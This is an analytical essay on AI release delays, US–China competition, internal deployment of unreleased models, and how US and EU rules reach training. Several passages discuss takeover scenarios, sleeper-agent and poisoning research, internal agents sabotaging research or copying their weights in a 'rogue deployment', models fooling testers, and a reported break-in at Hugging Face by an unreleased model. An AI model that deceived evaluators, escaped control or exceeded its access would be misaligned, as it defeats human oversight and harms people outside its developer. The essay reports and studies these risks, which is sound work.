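A launch can prompt competitors to work faster even if they never use the new model. In December 2025, about two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. According to press reports, he postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month. Training a new model takes much longer than a few weeks, so the memo could have affected GPT-5.2's final tuning and launch date but not most of the work behind it.

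A launch can also show other developers that a method works. Epoch AI points out that several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, OpenAI's first. Some used several times less computing power. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having little public information about how it was built.

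An announced but withheld model such as Mythos Preview probably puts less commercial pressure on rivals than a released one. ChatGPT's users could not switch to it because it was not for sale, so OpenAI had less reason to rush out a product in response. But competitors still learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. Anthropic could have prevented this only by keeping the model's existence secret, and then its partners could not have used it to repair their software.

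According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an unnamed American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. It is unclear whether the announcement made Zhipu work faster or Zhipu would have reached this level at the same time anyway.

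Chinese releases create urgency in the United States as well. In January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment", and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 caused similar alarm, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A US restriction cannot prevent these launches, and it could add to the pressure on US developers if removing better US models from the market makes the Chinese launches look more impressive.

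### Whether unrestricted competitors fill the space

Critics of the 2026 restrictions feared that competitors not subject to them would take over. The risk consultancy RANE warned that limits on US releases and exports could "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in developing and selling models abroad. The timing of two Chinese releases seemed to support this. Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July.

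Both were strong models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, against 56 for Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5.

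Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It beat both in tests of front-end programming (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

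Kimi K3 lagged much further behind the best US models in tests of its cyber abilities. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best US models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests. These results are preliminary and cover one type of skill, so they show only that the lag varies greatly between tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably about six.

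Broader estimates of the lag behind the frontier mostly fall between four and eight months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports AISI's range for open models. Epoch AI's estimates use an index that combines many benchmarks.

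| Source of the estimate | What it compares with the best US or closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber abilities |
| AISI | Open models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
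| Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk | Chinese models | About 7 months on average |

Most of these figures depend on release dates, which makes them harder to use as evidence about release restrictions. Postponing a US launch narrows the public gap even if the private lead stays the same. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate because Chinese developers tend to release their best models more quickly than US developers do. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, according to a comparison with private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*

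The suspension of Fable 5 cannot have done much to help Z.ai or Moonshot build these models. Z.ai released its model four days after the Commerce Department's letter. Moonshot released Kimi K3 after 34 days, but Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a training run, and preparing one takes more time, so Moonshot must have done most of its work before 12 June. Fable 5 had been back on sale for 15 days when Kimi K3 came out.

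The suspension could have helped Chinese developers find customers, which is a separate question from progress. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models, according to the National Law Review. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's figures can mislead because most users of Claude reach it in other ways. A single figure also cannot show whether customers switched to Chinese models after 12 June. The two House committees attribute the spread of Chinese models in US companies to low cost, easy customization and performance close to the frontier, all of which Chinese developers could offer before the suspension.

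Foreign customers have a new reason to move to Chinese open-weight models, which they can download and keep using whatever officials in Washington decide. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that US power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Customers may move slowly, as their contracts expire, so sales from the summer of 2026 would not show the full effect.

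Later evidence does not suggest that Chinese developers have caught up. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that their lag could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls, their domestic chips and the crackdown on distillation. A growing lag after that crackdown would fit the view that copying matters, but the chip restrictions could also cause it.

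### The argument against acting alone

Developers use the fear of being overtaken to argue against restraint. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones get ahead and loses its influence over how the technology develops.

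Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the same reasoning to countries in September. He wrote that any slowdown would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If US developers slowed by more than that lead, Chinese ones would overtake them, so he wants to make the lead as large as possible before any slowdown. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

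Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody has specified how large a lead the US would need before slowing down. When she put the question to people in Washington who wanted to widen the gap first, none had a clear answer. Without a number, officials can always say it is too early to slow down. She also argues that many American fears about China come from mistaking ambitions for achievements, while Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks.

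ChinaTalk questions the assumption that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed if US ones slowed down. Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy and fewer proven methods to adopt. US developers might also lose less than they expect by giving up computing power, since each further gain in capability requires several times more of it. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, produces a 13-month lead, then halving US developers' computing power would shorten their lead by about three months. This assumes that the past relationship between computing power and capability still holds, which is uncertain if AI models take over much of the research.

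The argument against acting alone is also stronger for a pause than for a delayed release, because a company can keep training while it delays a release. Anthropic's decisions fit this distinction. In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, it withheld Mythos Preview without waiting for competitors to do the same.

Its restraint did not keep similar abilities off the market for long. By July, four closed models on public sale had completed the simulated network attack in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not easily have done the same. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

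## Whether the race continues in private

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying a release unless the developer also slows training and internal use, because the developer can otherwise use the withheld model to build the next one. The author calls this recommendation tentative and wrote the essay quickly, while the US government was restricting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

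### The argument against delaying release alone

The essay is mainly about the possibility that an AI system seizes power, either in pursuit of goals that no human shares or on behalf of one person or a small group. The author describes a cycle that could lead to either disaster. A company uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does so. Otherwise the company uses it for research and the cycle starts again.

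In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which has goals of its own. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after people have lost the chance to intervene. The disaster follows a public release, but a strict check before release would arguably come too late, because Agent-5's goals depend on Agent-4, which did the research.

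The danger that a model will pass bad goals to its successor depends on how much of the research it does by itself. A model that designs the training has many more chances to shape its successor's goals than a programming assistant whose work people check. At Anthropic, people still controlled the research in autumn 2026 and used AI models mainly as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The danger therefore concerns future models more than those of 2026.

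Some experiments suggest that flaws can survive training unnoticed. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) cites researchers who built "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests but misbehave under specific conditions. It also cites a study in which as few as 100 corrupted training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. But the researchers planted the flaws in both cases, so neither experiment shows a model passing on its own goals.

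The author also doubts that it would work for a company to withhold a dangerous model until it was safe. A very capable model might appear safe in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition would push the company to use the model's abilities. The model might also escape, or thieves might steal its weights. A model that could fool the testers before release could probably fool them before internal use too, so these are better reasons to check earlier, weaker models than to move the same check to another stage.

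The rest of the argument is that public release teaches more people what AI can do, spreads its abilities beyond one company and lets independent researchers use it for safety work. The author believes a limited release, such as Project Glasswing, misses most of these benefits. The argument is convincing for public awareness but less so for cyber defence, where a few large software companies can repair products that millions of people use.

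### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR objected to relying on tests just before release. Testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys, because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it. For example, AI agents working inside the company can sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside computers. The objection does not depend on an AI takeover scenario. METR compares developing such models to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict precautions apply long before anyone deploys the result.

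METR still considers tests before release necessary. It wants developers to add tests for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecasts of a model's abilities before training, better security, and protection for whistleblowers. It also wants them to publish how they decide whether to build larger models. Developers could do all of this and still delay a release, whereas the AI Futures essay doubts the value of the delay.

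Later evidence supports METR's concern about internal agents. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, an unreleased model actually did harm outside its developer.

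A longer delay may also make theft more attractive. Delaney and Acharya point out that stealing an internal model immediately after training puts the thief at the frontier, while stealing a released model leaves the thief months behind its developer. Anthropic accepts the general point. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*.

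### A worked example of the gaps

Suppose that a leader and a rival each gain 15 points of capability a year. The rival's best internal model is 7.5 points behind the leader's, or half a year's progress, and the rival releases every model at once. The leader waits before each release, so that

public gap = private lead − leader's yearly growth × delay in years

If the leader waits two months, the public gap is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. If it waits six months, the public gap is 7.5 − 7.5 = 0, and the two companies appear level. The private lead is 7.5 points in both cases.

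Now suppose the leader's internal use of its models raises its growth to 18 points a year while the rival's stays at 15. After a year, the private lead is 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 points. With a six-month delay, the leader's public model is 9 points behind its internal one, so the public gap is 1.5 points.

| | Private lead | Public gap with a two-month delay | Public gap with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
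| Both companies grow by 15 points a year | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| One year after the leader's growth rises to 18 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The growth rates, starting lead and delays are assumptions, and the resulting gaps are calculated from them. The most important assumption is that the rival does not speed up. If its own internal models also raised its growth to 18, the private lead would stay at 7.5, and with a six-month delay the rival would be 1.5 points ahead in public.

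The example also shows that a delay can hide a growing lead without causing it. The leader speeds up because it uses its models internally, which it would do even if it released them immediately. A delay adds to the private lead only if release would have helped the rival, which could happen if the rival used the leader's models for research or copied them through distillation. If immediate release raised the rival's growth from 15 to 16 points a year, the lead after a year would be 9.5 points instead of 10.5, so the delay would account for at most 1 point of the lead.

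### How far ahead internal models are

America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models, which only company staff could use, were about two months ahead of the best public models. Part of this gap is unrelated to release restrictions, because engineers need weeks after training a model to make it refuse harmful requests, reduce its running costs and improve it at important tasks.

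Some launches have taken longer. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale 15 weeks after its staff received Mythos Preview. These intervals start from different events, so comparing them cannot show whether delays are getting longer.

A mandatory delay widens the gap between a developer's private and public models only if it lasts longer than the developer's own preparations for release. A 30-day review that ran alongside two months of engineering work would not postpone the release. But if companies submit nearly finished models, as officials reportedly prefer, they will have little of that work left to do during the review.

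*Beware delaying public deployment* uses Mythos Preview as its main example of a needless delay. This somewhat exaggerates what customers lacked, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 in the meantime. But the America First Policy Institute describes Fable as weaker than Mythos in AI research, cybersecurity and biology. Customers could buy much of what Mythos could do, but not all of the research ability that would help them build a competing model.

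Anthropic also kept training models while the government restricted its products. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, when export controls still applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to The Indian Express, METR later learned of three more unreleased models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. These dates are good evidence that private development continued, but they don't show how much better each model was.

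The most visible results from unreleased models are in mathematics. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on problems from a leading international competition. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Mills reports. These results do not show how many months ahead unreleased models are in general, because mathematical answers are easier to check than most work. Companies can also run their own models with far more computing power than customers can afford, so some of the advantage may come from computing power rather than a better model.

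OpenAI published a more systematic measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) disclosed internal figures for how well the company's models predict text, hoping developers would agree on shared safety limits. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the words or word fragments that actually come next. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's major mathematical results began after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. The chart also shows a gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

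Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that perplexity measures only pretraining and so misses at least half of what makes a model capable. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although OpenAI made great progress between them through post-training. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the text each company uses and how it splits words into fragments. The chart can therefore show that OpenAI's internal pretraining has advanced, but not the size of its lead over Anthropic or Google.

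Staff describe a much larger gap than any of these figures can confirm. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told Mills that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult to control in tests. These people may well know more than any outsider, but most of them are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. The most alarmed people may also be the most willing to talk to a journalist.

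Some staff at AI companies reportedly want their employers to stop training new models, while others have discussed ending public releases and keeping frontier models for internal use only. Ending releases would turn a temporary delay in public access into a permanent one. Business Today describes an intermediate option, in which companies would offer the models' abilities only through particular business, scientific and mathematical products. Customers would get some of the benefits but have little chance to discover what else the models could do.

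### How much internal models speed up research

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

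Its central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' are.

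The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but considers this very uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If the 80% figure is right, AI use accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and would by itself make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as the old rate.

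| Evidence | Result | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Measurement |
| The same comparison with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Measurement |
| AI's share of Anthropic's present acceleration | About 80% | METR's judgement |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times that without AI | Staff estimates in informal polls |
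| Abilities of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | "Far more powerful" | What people told Mills |

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than the measured acceleration. METR treats them as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering the polls and one person's gain is not the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The estimates and the measured acceleration could still both be roughly right. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, the work would take 54% of the original time, so they would be only 1.8 times as fast overall.

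Anthropic also reports that its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but more code need not mean better research. In its documentation for Opus 5.5, the company estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. The researcher Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own ratings of automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The interviews suggest a less advanced stage. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

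OpenAI attributes its faster progress in pretraining in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. This differs from METR's account of Anthropic, perhaps because the companies differ, or perhaps because OpenAI's explanation covers only pretraining, while the index METR used reflects everything that improves a model's test results.

A release delay hides more progress when capability growth speeds up, even moderately. In the worked example, a two-month delay hides 2.5 points when capability grows by 15 points a year, and 4.75 points when it grows 1.9 times as fast. Outsiders who judge progress by public models alone can therefore miss a change of pace. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR reached 1.9 partly by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released.

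The figures do not show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals in private. METR compared the company with its own past, and OpenAI and Google also use their internal models for research. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

### The case for withholding

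The most obvious reason to withhold a model is that someone might use it to do harm. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that a delay probably reduces this danger in the short term, at least for the first models with a real chance of contributing to a catastrophe, though the author does not think Mythos is one of them. Over roughly one to five years the effect is less clear, because gradual releases teach people about the dangers and help more defenders prepare. In the long term the author expects delays to be harmful, because the worst weapons may come from future superintelligent systems, and governing those systems well would then matter more than defending against hackers now.

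The long-term claim is the weakest of these because it depends on several uncertain forecasts about AI and weapons. A government responsible for hospitals and power grids has good reason to give more weight to the next few months. The type of danger matters too. The author thinks that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders. A developer could therefore block those requests and still release the model.

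Delaney and Acharya call the period before release an "adaptation buffer", during which security companies can use a model to repair software before attackers get anything similar. After the launch of Mythos, the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted that attackers would have comparable abilities in six months. It later said this estimate had "accelerated significantly", according to The Decoder. The company sells protection against such attacks and so benefits from alarm about them, but tests by AISI and CAISI also suggest that other developers soon built models with similar abilities. A buffer of a few months is useful only if defenders get the model at its start and have the staff to act on what they find.

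One could try to make this advantage permanent by keeping every public model well behind the best private one. The AI Futures essay calls this possibly the best strategy against misuse in the near and medium term, but says it would be expensive and hard to maintain. In the worked example, a constant six-month delay gives defenders with private access a 7.5-point advantage. If the restriction suddenly ended, public capability would jump by 7.5 points, and society would have had no time to adjust to the intermediate stages.

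Withholding a model also denies rivals a research tool and new answers to copy. The essay counts this as a benefit because it slows AI progress overall and lets the leading developer keep more of its lead. People who fear a careless competitor will value that lead. But a larger lead also concentrates power in one company, which is one of the two disasters that worry the author. Judging whether denying rivals this help is a benefit therefore requires deciding whether the leader or its competitors are more dangerous.

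Some people also defend delay on political grounds, because a government that learns to hold back releases might later restrict internal use or training. The author finds this quite possible and asks only that people who support delays for this reason say so openly. Anthropic did delay pretraining for a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI paused training after an incident. But both companies were responding to security problems that arose before release, so neither case shows that delaying a release led a company to slow its internal work.

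A developer can also inform outsiders without giving them the model. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internally deployed models. Through METR's work at Anthropic, the public learned that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts as necessary to avoid giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

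The information also came late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had finished training two newer models by then. Disclosure could answer part of the AI Futures objection, but only if it kept pace with development.

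### Releasing a model before using it for research

*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests in a footnote that companies should release a model before using it for their own AI research, at least if it can fully or nearly automate that research. Developers now decide on release and internal use separately. Under this rule, if a government delayed a release by six months, the developer would also have to wait six months before using the model to build its successor. In the paper's worked example, the leader would lose some of the extra growth it gets from internal use, so restricting release would slow private progress too.

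The rule would also give developers a strong incentive to rush safety tests and release too soon. If a developer wanted to use its new model for research, each month of careful testing would delay that research as well as sales. Rivals would get the same research tool at the same time, so the whole field might move faster once the model was released.

A model such as Mythos Preview is a harder case because Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general sale, so this rule would have barred the company from any research use of it. The author seems willing to accept this consequence for models that can automate research. If a model would be unacceptably dangerous both inside and outside the company, training it may be too dangerous, since the model could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

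Internal use can also help a developer find out whether a model behaves as intended. The author gives this some weight but would prefer that companies first try models on work with lower stakes than AI research. The two kinds of work would be hard to separate in practice, since a programmer who asks a model to repair a tool may be doing ordinary engineering or helping to train the next model. The rule would also need to define release. If selling a version with weaker research abilities counted as release, a company could sell that version and keep the full one for itself.

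### Giving rivals access to internal models

Under a proposal called internal model transparency, companies could use a model internally without releasing it publicly, but they would have to offer the same model to researchers at other frontier companies. The proposal aims to weaken the incentive to automate AI research by making companies share the advantage.

Suppose Google DeepMind is better at scientific AI and Anthropic is better at programming. Normally, Anthropic could use its programming model to build a scientific model that beats DeepMind's. Under the proposal, DeepMind could use the same programming model and combine it with its own scientific data, which it would not have to share. Anthropic would have paid for a tool that helped its rival win. Each company would then have less reason to invest in such tools and more reason to wait for the others to build them, so progress should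 eventually slow even without a direct limit on training.

In the earlier example of a model worth 10 on the market and 6 in internal research, a large enough penalty for releasing the model removed the 10 but not the 6. Sharing the model with rivals would reduce the 6, since much of a research tool's competitive value comes from exclusive access.

The proposal's author admits that it would probably speed up AI progress at first, because companies that had fallen behind could rejoin the race. In the worked example, a rival with access to the leader's internal model might improve by 18 points a year, as the leader does, instead of 15. After a year, the private lead would still be 7.5 points instead of 10.5, but the rival would be 3 points more capable than without access. A slowdown would also be harder to agree on with more strong companies. The promised slowdown would come later, and only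 if companies cut their investment. They might not, because programming models also earn them a lot of money from customers.

Shared access could improve safety much sooner. Researchers at Anthropic or DeepMind might have noticed problems in the OpenAI models that later broke into Hugging Face. But wider access would also create more opportunities for theft and misuse, and competitors could train on the answers of models they cannot use today. The public would learn little unless the rule also covered independent evaluators. Internal model transparency would therefore reduce one company's lead over the others but could leave all of them far ahead of everyone else.

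A rule limited to the United States would also let Chinese developers automate research without sharing anything. The author believes that China would probably accept a joint agreement, since followers gain most from access. The author also believes the agreement would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors would only have to compare the model a company uses internally with the one it offers to rivals. That comparison is harder than it sounds, because an inspector must first know that no small, closed-off team at the company is using a better model. A company could also offer rivals a weakened version or charge more than anyone could afford. The author acknowledges that checking any rule on internal models would take far more technical capacity than the US government now has.

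## Whether release rules reach the developer's own training

Most laws on frontier AI apply when a developer sells a model or gives outsiders access to it, after most of the training is over, though a few duties arise earlier. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed some of their own training without any government ordering them to.

### Three tests of reach

A rule can directly stop or change training only if it meets three conditions. The event that triggers the rule must happen before or during training. Someone outside the company must be able to see that it has happened, and someone must have the power to order a stop.

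A ban on selling a model without a licence meets these conditions for sales but not for training. Sales are public, and a court can forbid them. But the developer can legally train the model for a year before applying for the licence, and for another year after being refused.

Such a ban can still influence training, because a developer that expects a refusal has less to gain from building the model. Suppose the model in the earlier example, worth 10 on the market and 6 in internal research, costs 8 to train. If r is the chance of a refusal, the model's expected value to the developer is 6 + 10(1 − r), which exceeds the training cost only when r is below 0.8. If training costs 5, the internal value alone exceeds the cost, so even a certain refusal would not prevent training. This indirect influence therefore weakens as models become more useful for research.

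Expecting a refusal can also lead a developer to change how it trains. If approval is worth 10 to the developer and extra safety work costs 2, the work is worth doing when it raises the chance of approval by more than 20 percentage points. A developer that never plans to sell the model doesn't have this incentive.

### The US order and the August framework

Under Executive Order 14409, a review starts only when a developer chooses to submit a model, which may still be under development. Section 3 of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so officials cannot use the order to stop a training run or a release.

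Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The August framework would limit employees' access to the model during the 30-day review. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) also reports this limit, based on Axios' sources. It is unclear whether the limit would restrict the number of employees, the kinds of work or both, and which versions of the model it would cover. If it covers only the submitted version, staff could keep working with an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) or train the same base model in another direction.

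Even a strict limit would slow a developer only slightly. In the earlier worked example, the leader's internal use of its models added 3 points a year to its growth. Losing all of that for 30 days would set it back about a quarter of a point, compared with a private lead of 7.5 points. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because staff could go back to the previous model. The developer also chooses when to submit, so it can finish its most important research with the model first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for more than a month before any outside partner did.

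### Export controls

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 restricted people inside Anthropic, because it applied to access by any foreign national, including the company's own employees.

But the letter named two finished models. It did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using them, and it did not cover the successor to Mythos that reportedly finished training later that month.

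In principle, the department could send a letter about a model still in training and bar foreign researchers from its weights. That would hurt a company with many foreign researchers, but their American colleagues could continue the training run. The department would also have to rely on the company's own records to know who had worked on what. Lawyers have questioned whether remote use of a model should be treated as an export, and a court might share their doubts, though these are weaker when an engineer handles the weights directly.

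### A federal bill that asks for the weights

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would give officials more information than the June order does. Developers of advanced systems would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, whether or not they planned a release.

Kwon and Casper identify two weaknesses in the bill. It bans deployment by developers that do not take part, but defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that ignored a request could keep using its model internally without breaking that ban. Officials would also need to know that a powerful model existed before they could ask for it, and they would see no sign of one that never left the company. Kwon and Casper think a company could run such a model for years, in breach of its duty to take part,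 unless an employee reported it.

### Internal use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions people need to use it. For systems, the act applies when a system is placed on the market or put into service, and "putting into service" includes supply "for own use". For general-purpose models on their own, the act mentions only placing on the market.

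It is therefore disputed whether the act covers a model that its developer keeps in-house. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a legal analysis in December 2025. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* calls the matter an open question but finds several ways in which the act could apply. The act could apply if a developer put a system into service for its own use in the EU, or made one available there for its own business. It could also apply if the developer's employees in the EU used the system, or used only the output of a system running elsewhere, such as code written by a model in California.

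The narrower reading relies on lawmakers having written "putting into service" for systems but not for models. They could have used the phrase for both if they had wanted to cover a general-purpose model that a company merely uses. Apollo Research answers with Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work inside a company without tools and permissions, so most internal models would count as placed on the market.

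This answer is good but not conclusive. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding on their own. Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable models, should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which supports Apollo Research's view for frontier models in particular. Kwon and Casper share this reading but note that important boundaries remain untested.

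### The research exemptions

Two exemptions in the EU AI Act determine how much of a developer's research it covers. The first, Article 2(6), excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. It also cites EU chemicals law, where scientific research means controlled experiments on a laboratory scale. On that view, the exemption would cover a model built only to study how neural networks work, but not a programming model that helps build the next commercial product. The European Commission could decide otherwise, since the act does not define scientific research.

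Article 2(8), which matters more for training, excludes from the EU AI Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research notes that nobody has settled exactly which activities this covers, and lists pretraining and post-training as candidates.

Suppose a company uses one model to write and debug the training software for the next. Apollo Research reads the act as covering the first model, because the company has put it into service, but not yet the second, which is still being built. European officials could ask how the company controls the first model, but they would have much less say over the second.

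Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model reaches the market, so further training of a released model seems to fall outside the exemption. A developer might then have duties when updating its public model but not when training a much more capable successor.

### Notification and the Code of Practice

One duty under the EU AI Act can arise during training. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so they can often know before the run ends that a model will pass the threshold.

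A notification gives officials early warning of a large model, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply before continuing. The duty to notify also may not cover a model that its developer never intends to offer in the EU, because the act defines a provider partly by what it places on the market.

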